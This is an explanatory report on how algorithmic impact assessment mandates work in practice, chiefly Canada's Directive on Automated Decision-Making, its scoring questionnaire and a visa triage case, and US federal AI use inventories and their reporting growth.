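# What algorithmic impact assessment mandates changed in practice

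## What these mandates require and how to tell whether they worked

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured written review of the harm that decision-making software could do and of the measures against that harm. The organisation that plans to use the software usually writes it. Since 2019 several governments have made these assessments compulsory, or have required organisations to list their systems publicly or have them audited. A mandate here means any such binding rule, whether in statute or government policy. Most of the experience so far comes from Canada, the US federal government, New York City, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and the European Union. The rules mainly cover software that public bodies use on the public, though New York City's law binds employers and the EU's binds large online platforms.

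### A benefit claim sorted by software

A benefit office may receive more claims than its staff can check. It might use software to score each new claim by how likely it is to contain an error or fraud. The office then pays low-scoring claims without investigation and sends high-scoring ones to an investigator, who may ask for bank statements, visit the claimant's home and refuse the claim.

The scoring software is an automated decision system, meaning software that makes a decision about a person or helps an official or employer make it. It counts as one even though a human signs the refusal. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rule for Canadian federal departments, covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers".

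Several things can go wrong here without anyone intending harm. If the office trained the model on past investigations, the model may have learned whom investigators used to suspect rather than who misreported their income. Its mistakes may harm one group more than another. An investigator who sees a high score may read an ambiguous bank statement as proof. A claimant who never hears about the score cannot contest it.

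Amsterdam built a very similar tool, Smart Check, which used 15 data points to pick out welfare applications for further investigation. An employee then checked them, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of a press investigation, the city revised the model after tests showed bias, but some biases, including one against women, remained when the city tried it on real applications, and the city scrapped it.

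### Where the idea came from

The practice of making organisations describe harm in writing before they act comes from environmental law. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a 1970 US law, a federal agency must prepare an environmental impact statement before it carries out or approves a project with potentially significant effects. The law does not require the agency to choose the least harmful option or to weigh the harm in any particular way. The US Supreme Court restated this in a May 2025 case about a railway in Utah, calling the law "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). The hope is that officials who must describe a harm in public will avoid some of it.

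Congress extended the method to personal data in 2002, when it required federal agencies to write privacy impact assessments, a duty that two agencies could discharge very differently. The step to algorithms came from Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a proposal for public agencies from the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York. They wanted each agency to

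- assess its existing and proposed systems itself;
- let outside researchers examine them over time;
- tell the public what it had, and what it planned, before buying;
- take public comments;
- give people a way to challenge a poor assessment or a harmful system.

Reisman and colleagues thought that environmental statements had made agencies more sensitive to environmental values but had not ended environmental damage. They were less satisfied with the data protection assessments that European law requires, because organisations need not publish them and no outside researcher reviews them. They also warned that without oversight the new algorithmic assessments could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget". They proposed a right of challenge before an oversight body or court that could keep a system out of use. Governments adopted only parts of the proposal. Canada's directive,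 for instance, requires departments to assess their systems and publish the results, but it provides no public comment period or procedure for challenging an assessment.

### Four instruments

Under self-assessment, the organisation that wants the system assesses it. In Canada, the senior official in charge of a programme must complete the assessment and publish the final results before the system goes live. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, ranging from slight, brief effects to irreversible ones. A high level adds requirements but does not block the system. As the level rises, qualified experts must review the system, a human must make the final decision, and someone more senior must approve the launch.

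Public listing requires less work. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House office that supervises US federal agencies, requires each agency to list its uses of AI at least once a year and to post a public version. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Americans call such a list an inventory, while Canadians, Britons and the Dutch call it a register. An entry does not judge whether the use is acceptable. If it reveals something alarming, any response depends on a journalist or a claimant's lawyer reading it and being able to act on it by some other route.

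In a third-party audit, someone outside the organisation does the measuring. New York City's law on hiring software requires a yearly bias audit, in which an independent auditor calculates how the tool's results differ by sex, race and ethnicity. The main measure is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the results. The city's official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), says an auditor may not work for the employer or the software vendor, have helped build or run the tool, or have a direct financial interest in either company. However, the city does not vet auditors, and the law does not require any action after a bad result. An employer whose tool has an impact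 ratio of 0.5 may keep using it under this law, although ordinary discrimination law, which other bodies enforce, still applies.

The fourth instrument is a set of minimum practices, with a duty to stop using AI that does not meet them. The same US memorandum applies it to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The agency must test the system before use, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the operators, keep human oversight, offer an appeal where appropriate and give users and the public a way to comment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment and comment on it, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must document all this and be ready to report it to the Office of Management and Budget, but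 it does not have to publish the assessment. Outsiders see only the yearly inventory and summaries of the cases where the agency waived a practice or decided that a use in a presumptively high-impact category was not high-impact.

Here an agency must act on a bad result. It must "safely discontinue" a high-impact use that lacks the minimum practices, and it must also stop a use if it cannot adequately reduce the risk. However, the agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice in writing on the ground that following it would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. So the agency that runs the system also decides whether it is required to stop.

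### Four levels of evidence

Asking whether a mandate "worked" can mean asking about coverage, filing, change or effect. A good deal of confusion comes from answering a question about one of these with evidence about another.

Coverage means whether a rule applies to a system. Suppose the investigator in the benefit office gives the fraud score the same weight as each of four other considerations. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* puts the software in scope, because any score that an officer sees while deciding is enough. A US agency could argue that the score is not a principal basis for the refusal and so not high-impact. New York's test is for hiring, but if it were applied to benefits, it would probably exclude the software too, because the score must be the only criterion, outweigh every other criterion or overrule the other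 evidence. Suppose the office then replaces the model with rules that its own experts wrote. The software no longer counts as AI under the US memorandum. The Canadian directive still covers it, unless the rules merely apply criteria from legislation that need no judgment, such as age or province of residence. In all three places, the organisation that would bear the duty makes the first decision about scope, an arrangement known as self-classification.

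The filing level covers whether the organisation produced the document on time and put it where the rule requires. It also covers the document's quality, because a claimant learns nothing from a form full of one-word answers, even if it is on file.

Change means that someone altered, delayed or withdrew a system because of the assessment, listing or audit. A benefit office, for example, might drop a variable that stood in for nationality, or postpone the launch until it had trained its staff.

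Effect is whether the people concerned fared better, such as by facing fewer groundless investigations or getting paid sooner. Change does not guarantee it. When a city withdraws a biased scoring tool, staff go back to choosing whom to investigate, and often nobody knows whether they are more or less biased than the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York's law, notes the same lack of information in hiring, where no law requires employers to disclose the bias of their human reviewers. A job seeker who avoids the software cannot tell whether human review is any fairer.

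Evidence gets scarcer from one level to the next. An outsider can count documents on a website, but showing that claimants did better requires data on outcomes before and after. If anyone has that data, the office does.

### The unknown total

Even compliance is hard to measure without knowing how many systems a mandate covers. In a hypothetical case, a government requires its departments to publish an assessment of every automated decision system, and a researcher finds 30 assessments online. If the departments run 40 such systems, the compliance rate is 75%. If they run 300, it is 10%. The researcher doesn't know the total, and the departments may not know it either.

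Departments decide for themselves which systems the rule covers, so they can change the total used to calculate compliance. Suppose the total is 40 and 30 systems have been assessed. If departments then decide that eight of the remaining ten fall outside the rule, compliance rises from 75% to 94% (30 of 32) without any new assessments. Some of those eight decisions may be correct, but an outsider can't tell which.

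The New York study uses the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document means a breach or means that the rule did not apply. *Null Compliance* lists seven reasons why a search for an employer's audit might find nothing. For example, the employer may use no such tool, may have concluded that its tool is out of scope, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have completed the audit and decided not to publish it. Researchers can therefore report a compliance rate but not a non-compliance rate.

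The published documents are also a skewed sample. The study's researchers suspected that employers post flattering audits and withhold damaging ones. As Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains, a company's lawyers may judge that ignoring the law is less risky than publishing figures that a plaintiff could use. If so, published audits will make the average tool look better than it is.

Environmental reviews have similar problems. GAO, the federal audit office, reported in *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014) that government-wide figures on most environmental reviews were not readily available, more than forty years after the law took effect. Most agencies tracked only full impact statements, which the White House council that oversees the law estimated at less than 1% of all reviews.

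### Changes that might have happened anyway

If departments altered 12 of the 30 assessed systems within a year, some of those changes might have happened without the assessments, because departments also alter software when vendors ship updates, budgets shrink or a newspaper runs a story. A comparison group helps estimate how many. If departments also altered nine of 30 similar systems that were too old for the rule to cover, the assessments would plausibly account for three changes rather than 12. With only 30 systems in each group, a difference of three could easily be due to chance.

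A count of published assessments can also understate a mandate's effect. An official might work through the questionnaire, dislike the answers and abandon the project. That would be the mandate working at its best, but the official may never publish anything, because the duty to publish applies to systems that go live.

Smart Check shows how hard it can be to separate the causes of an outcome. The city tested for bias, revised the model, ran a pilot and then abandoned the project. Meanwhile, according to reporting on the Pulitzer Center website, at least one critic argued that the tool endangered welfare recipients' rights in a way no technical adjustment could fix. The pilot results appear to be the direct cause of the withdrawal. It is harder to say how much the earlier tests or the opposition contributed, and harder still to say whether a city under no pressure to assess its tools would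 have run such a careful pilot.

In a small classroom experiment reported in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) had 38 students work in teams to fill in one of three real assessment forms for an imaginary AI product. Afterwards, half the students named a different value, such as fairness or safety, as the most urgent to address. This is weak evidence that the forms caused the change, because every team filled one in and an hour's discussion without a form might have done the same. Comparing the forms gives stronger evidence. Five students who used Microsoft's form, which explicitly mentions stereotyping, newly listed it among their top concerns, and no student who used another form did. Even so, the experiment shows only a change in what students thought, not in a working system.

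Overlapping duties also make it harder to tell what an assessment changed. GAO found that the effects of environmental reviews were hard to separate from those of other federal and state reviews required for the same project, and that most evidence of benefit was qualitative. A benefits office may likewise have to complete a privacy assessment, a security review and an equality analysis for the same software. Where no comparison group exists, the best substitute is a dated internal record in which an official cites a finding from the assessment as the reason for a change.

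## Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

Canada's directive took effect on 1 April 2019 and gave federal departments a year to comply. A department's own answers to a questionnaire set the impact level, from I to IV, which determines most of what the department must do. Software may decide a case alone at Level II, but a human must make the final decision at Level III.

### From answers to an impact level

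Canada's impact assessment questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about the department's measures against it, according to the federal government's official guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (updated in May 2026). Answers are scored, and the risk questions are worth up to 169 points in total.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
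| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

A system can reach Level II on the data questions alone, since 55 points is 33% of the total. The impact questions cover people's rights, health and economic interests, and how easily someone could reverse a wrong decision.

The mitigation questions can yield 77 points. Ten of these are for consulting people inside and outside government. The other 67 are for such things as checking data quality, keeping an audit trail, offering an appeal and protecting privacy. The calculation then goes as follows:

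1. Add up the risk points to get the raw impact score.
2. Add up the mitigation points. If they come to at least 80% of the maximum, which in practice means 62 points, take 15% off the raw impact score. Otherwise leave it alone.
3. Divide the result by 169. A system at 25% or below is at Level I, one at 26% to 50% is at Level II, one at 51% to 75% is at Level III, and anything higher is at Level IV.

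Suppose the benefit office's fraud-scoring tool receives 90 risk points. That is 53% of 169, which puts the tool at Level III. If the office has 62 mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the 90, leaving 76.5. That is about 45% of 169, which lowers the tool to Level II.

The table lists the main duties at each level in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text of the directive.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
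|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A human must make it | A human must make it |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with a check that staff completed them |
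| Approval to launch | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The drop from Level III to Level II means the benefit office's software could refuse a claim without a human looking at it. The deputy head, the department's most senior official, no longer has to approve the launch, and staff can read documentation instead of taking a course. The office still needs one expert reviewer.

An office needs at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points to get the deduction, and additional points don't increase it. Because consultation is worth only ten points, an office that consulted nobody could still earn the other 67 and take the full deduction. The deduction changes the level only for systems with raw scores a little above a boundary. A raw score between 51% and about 59% drops from Level III to Level II, and one between 76% and about 88% drops from Level IV to Level III. A tool with a raw score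 of 65% stays at Level III however good its safeguards are.

The Government of Canada's official guide requires departments to adopt certain measures at each level and states that their "implementation does not alter the impact level assigned to a project". This probably means only that a department cannot carry out the measures for Level III and then declare the project Level II. The department can still change the level by completing a new assessment, and the guide tells departments to complete one at the start of the design phase and another just before launch. Measures that the department adopts in between could count towards the 62 points in the second assessment. Some of those points are for measures that the directive requires of every system, such as a way to challenge the decision.

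The deduction is defensible because it gives departments a reason to build safeguards early. But it is odd that it can remove the requirement that a person make the decision in exchange for an audit trail and a privacy review, which help to reconstruct a bad decision afterwards.

The guide's instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when an answer is unknown is harder to defend. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a team gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it means that a team that doesn't ask its vendor about risks can score lower than one that does. Suppose the benefit office cannot get the answers that account for six of its 90 risk points from its software vendor. It then scores 84, or 49.7%, and lands at Level II without any mitigation.

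### Who checks the answers

From Level II upwards, someone outside the project team must review the questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (January 2025) tells reviewers to start by checking the department's answers against the evidence and confirming the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they should stop until the department has resolved them. They then examine the data, model, fairness, privacy and security, and classify their concerns as major or minor. Reviewers need at least five years of relevant experience or an equivalent mix of education and work, and the guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review.

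Peer review is a more serious check than anything in the questionnaire, but it has gaps. The department chooses the reviewer and may pay for the review. The guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest and leaves the department to manage it. The department can publish a plain-language summary instead of the full report if it justifies doing so. It may also reject a recommendation if it gives reasons, which the guide encourages but does not require it to publish. Level I systems need no reviewer, so a wrong answer on the questionnaire that lowers a system to Level I also removes the reviewer who might have caught the mistake.

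### Five assessments, then 22

*Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a staff report by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies for consultations in 2022, counted five published assessments since the directive took effect. The three officials explained that the rule applied only to systems that departments had developed or bought after April 2020, that many departments moved staff to other work during the pandemic, and that some may not have heard of the directive or known which systems it covered. They expected the number to rise as more projects came within the directive's scope.

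The number of publicly available assessments rose slowly, from 18 in April 2024 to 22 in August 2024. The April figure drew attention because the Tracking Automated Government register, compiled by academic researchers, then listed 303 automated tools. Eighteen assessments for 303 tools is about 6%, which looks like a very low compliance rate.

Many tools on such a list would not need an assessment, so the figure isn't a compliance rate. The directive covers only software that makes or supports an administrative decision, one that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's guide on scope excludes spam filters, chatbots that direct people to government websites, tools for drafting or research, and experiments that affect no real client. The directive also binds only about 97 institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency, a large user of automated tools,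 is exempt under its own founding law, and the Canadian Armed Forces fall outside the definition of a department. National security systems are also exempt, although the government encourages departments to follow as much of the directive as they safely can. A system from before April 2020 needs no assessment until the department significantly modifies it.

Researchers looking for AI could also easily miss rule-based software, which the directive covers too, so some covered systems could be missing from the 303 and from every other list.

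### The AI Register of November 2025

In November 2025 the federal government published its own list, a register like those Britain and the Netherlands already had. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, an official timeline, describes it as an early version for gathering feedback. Officials assembled it from existing sources, including published impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and responses to access-to-information requests. It could therefore omit systems that those sources did not mention.

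*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register, which came from 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies. Of these systems, 44% were still in development and 39% were in production. Departments had built 43% themselves and obtained 38% from vendors, including 46 systems from Microsoft.

About 21% of the systems in the register, or 88, use personal information. Most decisions about individuals need some, so 88 is a crude guess at how many registered systems the directive might cover. It could be too high, because some of the 88 are still in development or belong to exempt bodies such as the revenue agency, or too low, because a quarter of the entries do not specify their data and rule-based software may not appear at all. Still, it suggests that 303 was several times too large as a total for the directive, and that departments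 had assessed well over 6% of the systems they should have.

Employees rather than the public use 86% of the systems. This figure looks more reassuring but is less informative, because the directive can apply to systems that employees use. For example, it covers a fraud score that an officer reads before refusing a benefit.

Das and colleagues focused more on what the entries leave out. They read each one using a framework that divides public-sector algorithmic systems into three parts: the algorithm and its data, the bureaucratic procedures around it, and the judgment that staff still exercise. The entries gave the most detail on technical capabilities and expected efficiency gains. They rarely explained how departments train staff to interpret the output or recognise a failure. Many did not mention possible errors, even for tasks where errors are certain, such as classifying or summarising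 documents. For example, the entry for a system that checks identity documents for social insurance numbers describes the check as working "when certain criteria are met" but does not discuss poor images or new kinds of fraud.

The study is based on what departments chose to write down. Its researchers acknowledge that they could not observe the systems in use, so a department whose entry omits training may well train its staff thoroughly. The coding was also interpretive. The first author made the initial codes, the other three discussed them, and the team did not measure how often separate coders would agree. It may also be too much to expect an inventory to describe how officials use their discretion. An impact assessment seems a better place for that, but few of the 409 systems can have one, given how few assessments departments had published a year earlier.

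### Amendments and enforcement

Bitar and colleagues also listed weaknesses in the original directive. It covered only services to the public, so departments did not have to assess software that made decisions about their own employees. Departments had to test their data for bias but not their models. They had to obtain a peer review but did not have to publish it, and it was unclear when they had to release the assessment. The April 2023 version addressed each of these weaknesses. New systems had until October 2023 to meet the added requirements and existing systems had until April 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

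The government amended the directive again on 24 June 2025. According to its own summary, the changes made systems more transparent, strengthened the accountability of senior officials and improved testing and monitoring. *Responsible AI in the Canadian public sector*, a blog post by Button, a company that helps governments complete these assessments, gives 24 June 2026 as the compliance deadline for systems that predate the amendment. That date is uncertain because the post also lists deputy ministers as approvers of Level II systems, which neither the 2023 text nor the 2024 proposals required. If the date is right, the transition period is now over. It would have mattered mainly for systems dating from between April 2020 and June 2025, since the directive still doesn't cover older systems that departments haven't modified.

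Under the government's general framework for enforcing its internal rules, the consequences of a breach range from training and persuasion to financial penalties for individual officials and limits on a department's authority. When the directive was three years old, Bitar and colleagues reported that the Treasury Board Secretariat had not taken any disciplinary action over it. A department that cannot meet a requirement can ask a government-wide review board for an exception.

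The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat seems to have thought that supervision was too light. Its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) made it a goal to "increase and verify departmental compliance". It proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister approve each assessment and, before launch, send the secretariat a summary of how the system met the directive. The secretariat would then publish an annual digest of these summaries. Some version of this proposal probably survived into the final text, because the 2026 guide to the questionnaire instructs departments to approve their updated assessments and cites a second reporting clause that the 2023 directive did not contain.

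A named official's signature creates some accountability, because that person can be embarrassed later. But the same official runs the programme that would use the software. The secretariat's technology office is responsible for overseeing compliance and also helps departments fill in the questionnaire. Nobody outside government has a formal role in enforcement, apart from the expert reviewers whom departments choose.

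### The visa triage system

The best-documented case is a system that Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada uses to sort temporary resident visa applications from overseas. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared the department's published assessment and the expert review of the system with what applicants wrote online.

According to the assessment, the system sorts applications into tiers by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. An officer then checks whether those applicants are admissible to Canada and can reconsider their eligibility if something looks wrong. The system never refuses anyone, and officers make the final decision on every application. They do not see the triage rules or the system's analysis, which should stop them from treating an unfavorable tier as evidence against an applicant.

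The assessment placed the system at Level II. The department rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", reasoning that the system only triages, automates only favourable findings and follows existing law. This reasonably describes the system's direct effects but leaves out the indirect ones. If software approves the simple cases quickly, everyone else's wait depends on how the department uses the time it saves, and Das and colleagues found little in the assessment about how routing affects the processing of applications. The assessment also gave little detail on which features of an application the system uses or how it defines the tiers. The department reported that it had tested for bias and kept audit trails and logs of when officers overrode the system, but it repeatedly noted that the documents were not public.

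The National Research Council, a federal research agency, carried out the peer review and supplied much of the missing technical detail. The model is a decision tree, which classifies an application by running it through a series of simple tests. Because refusals were relatively rare in the training data, the developers used under-sampling, which generally means discarding some of the common cases so that the model learns to recognise the rare ones. The reviewers called the overall approach "excellent, simple and clear" and endorsed retraining the model every three months. They mostly examined the modelling and spent little time on how officers make decisions.

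The reviewers also recommended trying more complex models, such as neural networks and random forests, which combine the results of many trees. The department kept its decision trees because they were easier to explain, so the one time the reviewers asked for something different, the system did not change. The refusal may well have been right. An auditor can follow a decision tree from top to bottom, and a more accurate model that nobody could explain might have been worse for applicants. But the people with the most use for an explanation do not get it, since officers do not see the rules and applicants get only the general description in the assessment.

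The department consulted immigration lawyers, among others, about the triage system, but their public complaints, as Das and colleagues describe them, concerned a different tool called Chinook. The department has used Chinook since 2018 to condense applications into a simplified view so that officers can work faster. Lawyers and advocates objected that some officers relied on the condensed version and refused people in standard wording that seemed unconnected to the applicants' evidence. The department responds that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions.

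That answer would not settle whether the directive covers Chinook, because the scope guide's examples of covered software include a tool that summarises client information for officers determining eligibility. Chinook's age is a better argument for excluding it. It was already in use two years before the April 2020 cut-off, so the directive would apply only if the department has since modified it significantly, which the department itself initially decides. Chinook, the tool that worried the lawyers, may therefore need no assessment, even though the triage system has an assessment and a published expert review and cannot refuse anybody.

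### What visa applicants wrote on Reddit

To see how applicants experienced the process, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from June 2021 to September 2025 in five Reddit discussion groups about Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts by topic into 42 clusters. The researchers closely read the roughly 160 posts (about 5%) in the three clusters that dealt specifically with temporary resident visas.

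One cluster was about refusals. A typical writer quoted a letter that gave a general reason, such as insufficient funds or weak ties to home, and asked other members what had actually gone wrong. In one case, officers had refused a transit visa to a man with a layover of about four hours. He had declared 1,500 Canadian dollars for his stay, and his friend asked the group, "Is this not enough?" Other members gave advice from their own cases, such as showing proof of property or an employer's letter granting leave.

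Another cluster was about waiting. Members compared the official processing time with their own and used the differences to make forecasts. One reported that the official figure had gone from around 210 days to more than 390, while another had just received an answer after 270. A pregnant woman whose parents had been refused once was deciding whether to apply again before the birth or wait a year. In the remaining cluster, people discussed when to apply, which documents to submit, and whether an American visa or a particular nationality would help.

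The researchers drew three contrasts between the official documents and these accounts. Applicants could not see the criteria and pieced them together from one another's cases. The same formal procedure was harder on some people than others, depending on their nationality and travel history. Delay itself harmed jobs and family plans, and the assessment's ratings did not capture that harm.

None of this shows that the triage system treated anyone badly. The posts are about the whole visa process and do not show which applications the software had sorted or approved. Officers made every refusal that the writers complained about. The researchers acknowledge that the posts do not represent applicants in general. People who get a quick approval have little reason to ask strangers for help, and deleted posts were missing from the data. The study also has no comparison with the period before the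 department introduced the system. It offers better evidence on the narrower question of whether publishing an assessment helps the people it concerns. The writers needed to know why an officer had refused them and how long they would wait, and a questionnaire about the design of a triage model does not contain that information.

### Whether the assessments have improved

The government's case that assessments have improved rests mainly on changes to the form. In 2023 it added questions about why the department wants to automate and the effects on people with disabilities. In 2025 it made the questions about systems, algorithms and impacts more detailed and gave departments more room to explain their answers. The form grew from 85 questions in the 2024 version to 106 in the current one. In 2024 the secretariat proposed asking, among other things, whether the department had checked if any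 variable could stand in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode may for race, and how much harm would follow if the system wrongly included or overlooked somebody.

Critics have examined how much a reader can learn from the answers. Das and colleagues found that only nine of the 65 risk questions in the visa assessment called for a written explanation, and most of the rest were closed. If a department answers that it has a process for testing for bias, an outsider learns that the process exists but not what the test found. Adding more questions of this type usefully makes it harder for a project team to overlook a problem, but does much less for an applicant or a lawyer who wants to know whether the team solved it. The peer reviews provide more information, as the visa case shows, but Level I systems have none and other departments may publish only a summary.

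Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that departments trying to comply wanted to know what standard they had to meet, and "that wasn't developed", according to testimony published on openparliament.ca. For example, the 2023 directive tells departments to develop processes for testing their data and models for unintended bias before launch, but it sets no limit on how large a difference between groups is acceptable. In 2024 the secretariat proposed that departments also record complaints and human overrides and correct the problems they reveal. That proposal set no limit either, so each department would still decide when a difference was large enough to count as a problem.

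## US federal inventories of AI uses

US agencies began listing their AI uses about three years before Canada published its register, and their latest inventory has almost nine times as many entries as Canada's. President Trump first required the listings by executive order in December 2020. Congress later put the requirement into law in the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defence authorisation act for 2023. Each year the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies what to report and how.

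### What agencies must list

Each entry describes a "use case", a particular purpose for which an agency develops, buys or uses AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* sets out the form. If the benefit office with the fraud score were a federal agency, it would explain in its entry what problem the score is meant to solve, what the software produces and what benefits the office expects. It would also state whether a vendor built the software, what data the software was trained on, whether it involves personal information and which demographic variables it uses. For a deployed use that the agency has labelled high-impact, the form has nine more questions about safeguards.

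Agencies must list uses that are in development, in a pilot, in operation or retired since the previous inventory, so the total includes uses that are not in operation.

Defence and intelligence agencies are exempt. Other agencies may leave out national security systems and basic and applied research. However, they must list a research project if its purpose is to build an AI application for the agency, if the AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, or if the agency has approved its move into operations.

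OMB also lists 20 common office uses of AI, such as drafting documents, summarising reports and generating code. An agency may report each of these once, no matter how many of its offices use AI that way. An agency may withhold an entry from the public version on legal grounds, but not to avoid embarrassment or hide a violation of the law.

### The early inventories

Most of the first inventories were incomplete. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reviewed the fiscal year 2022 inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. Three agencies reported no AI, and the other 20 reported 1,241 uses in total. Only five of the 20 supplied all the required information for every entry.

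The other 15 inventories had blanks, duplicates and entries that did not belong. Nine agencies included a total of 277 research projects, which the rules at the time excluded. The State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI. For 346 entries, more than a quarter of the total, the agency did not state whether the system was planned or running. GAO could confirm use for only 228 of all the entries.

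The agencies blamed staff errors and differing interpretations of the instructions. The Department of Veterans Affairs had entered "FDA approved" as a stage of development, explaining that none of the permitted answers fit and the form had no "other" option. This seems more like the result of a badly designed form than an attempt at concealment.

Agencies had cleared only 888 of the 1,241 entries for release, so the public saw fewer than GAO did. The Department of Energy had cleared none of its 117. GAO also counted an entry as undisclosed if the agency had left the release question blank, so the remaining 353 reflect both deliberate withholding and carelessness.

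The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had particular trouble with its inventory. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the inventory listed two uses of AI for cybersecurity, one of which was not AI. DHS reviewed entries before adding them but did not check whether they were AI. The department did not add facial comparison tools until late 2023. A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, called the late and incomplete disclosure "concerning" in EPIC's *Homeland Security adds facial comparison, machine learning uses to AI inventory* (2023).

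OMB expanded the reporting rules in 2024. Agencies had to identify the systems that affected people's rights or safety, describe the risks and say how they were managing them, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. OMB also published all agencies' 2024 entries together on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so readers no longer had to collect dozens of separate lists. GAO had recommended that 15 agencies correct their inventories, and as of August 2024 it still listed all 15 recommendations as open.

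### From 710 uses to 3,611

Federal agencies reported 710 uses of AI in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, according to the Brookings Institution study *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The number of agencies reporting any use rose from 21 to 41. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives the 2025 total as 3,611.

Accounts of the 2024 total differ. Brookings' figures imply about 2,130 uses in 2024 and a 69% increase in 2025. Government Executive gives a 2024 total of 1,757 and reports a 105% increase. The lower total may come from an earlier version of the 2024 inventory. *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, from the government technology news site FedScoop, is consistent with Brookings' figures.

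The measured growth also depends on the starting year. The public inventories had 888 entries in 2022 and 710 in 2023, though agencies are unlikely to have cut back on AI in between. By 2025, the public total had grown about fourfold from 2022, compared with about fivefold from 2023.

NASA's entries show how much of the growth in the inventories can come from reporting. The table gives the number of entries for NASA and the Department of Energy. The department's 2024 figure is calculated from the percentage rise that FedScoop reports.

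| Inventory | All reporting agencies | NASA | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (large civilian agencies, including undisclosed uses) | 1,241 | 390 | 117 |
| 2024 | about 2,130 | 18 | about 80 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 425 | 340 |

NASA's inventory grew from 18 entries in 2024 to 425 in 2025. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had not greatly changed its strategy or use of AI. She said it had begun to include research and development uses that it had not previously reported, after changes in the requirements and feedback on its 2024 submission.

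The 2022 figure supports this explanation, because NASA already had 390 entries that year. Some probably disappeared because GAO objected to research projects in the inventories, but that cannot explain the whole fall to 18. GAO found only 277 such projects across all nine agencies, so NASA must have had at least 113 entries that GAO did not class as research. NASA may have read the research exemption more broadly than GAO did.

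The government's total grew 69% from 2024 to 2025, or about 51% without NASA and about 40% without both NASA and the Department of Energy. The case for excluding Energy is weaker, because nobody there appears to have said that the latest rise was due to reporting. But its list also grew in 2023, which the department attributed to a clarification of what counted as research, and then shrank in 2024.

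Some of the remaining growth is surely real. An OMB official said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the largest agencies reported giving a major AI chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. The inventory barely reflects this wider access, because its grouping rule lets an agency report a common office use once whether ten people or 10,000 have the tool. In other places, better reporting makes growth look larger than it is.

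Comparing the same agencies over time removes the effect of agencies that began reporting later. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) did this for 11 agencies and found that their reported uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. However, OMB changed its instructions between those two inventories, so the counts may not be fully comparable. A better test would use the start dates that OMB asks agencies to report for pilots and operational systems. If a system began running in 2021 but first appears in the 2025 inventory, the new entry reflects better reporting. That test depends on agencies filling in the date, and it doesn't cover uses still in development.

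Of the 3,611 entries, nearly 60% of those with a known stage are in development or a pilot, according to Brookings, and about 9% are retired, according to FedScoop. That leaves roughly 1,100 in full operation.

### Following one system from year to year

A lawyer who wants to know what became of a fraud-scoring tool that an agency listed in 2024 needs an identifier that stays the same, because the agency may have changed the tool's name or description. OMB's form includes one, but its instructions let agencies delete that column from the public version.

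Brookings found that the 2025 lists from the Departments of Education, State, and Health and Human Services, among others, had no identifiers, and that the Treasury's numbering varied from office to office. OMB had also left identifiers out of its combined lists for 2023 and 2024. Brookings therefore had to match entries by agency and name, and could pair just over 1,000 across the 2024 and 2025 inventories, about half of the 2024 total. The agencies may have renamed, merged or stopped using the rest.

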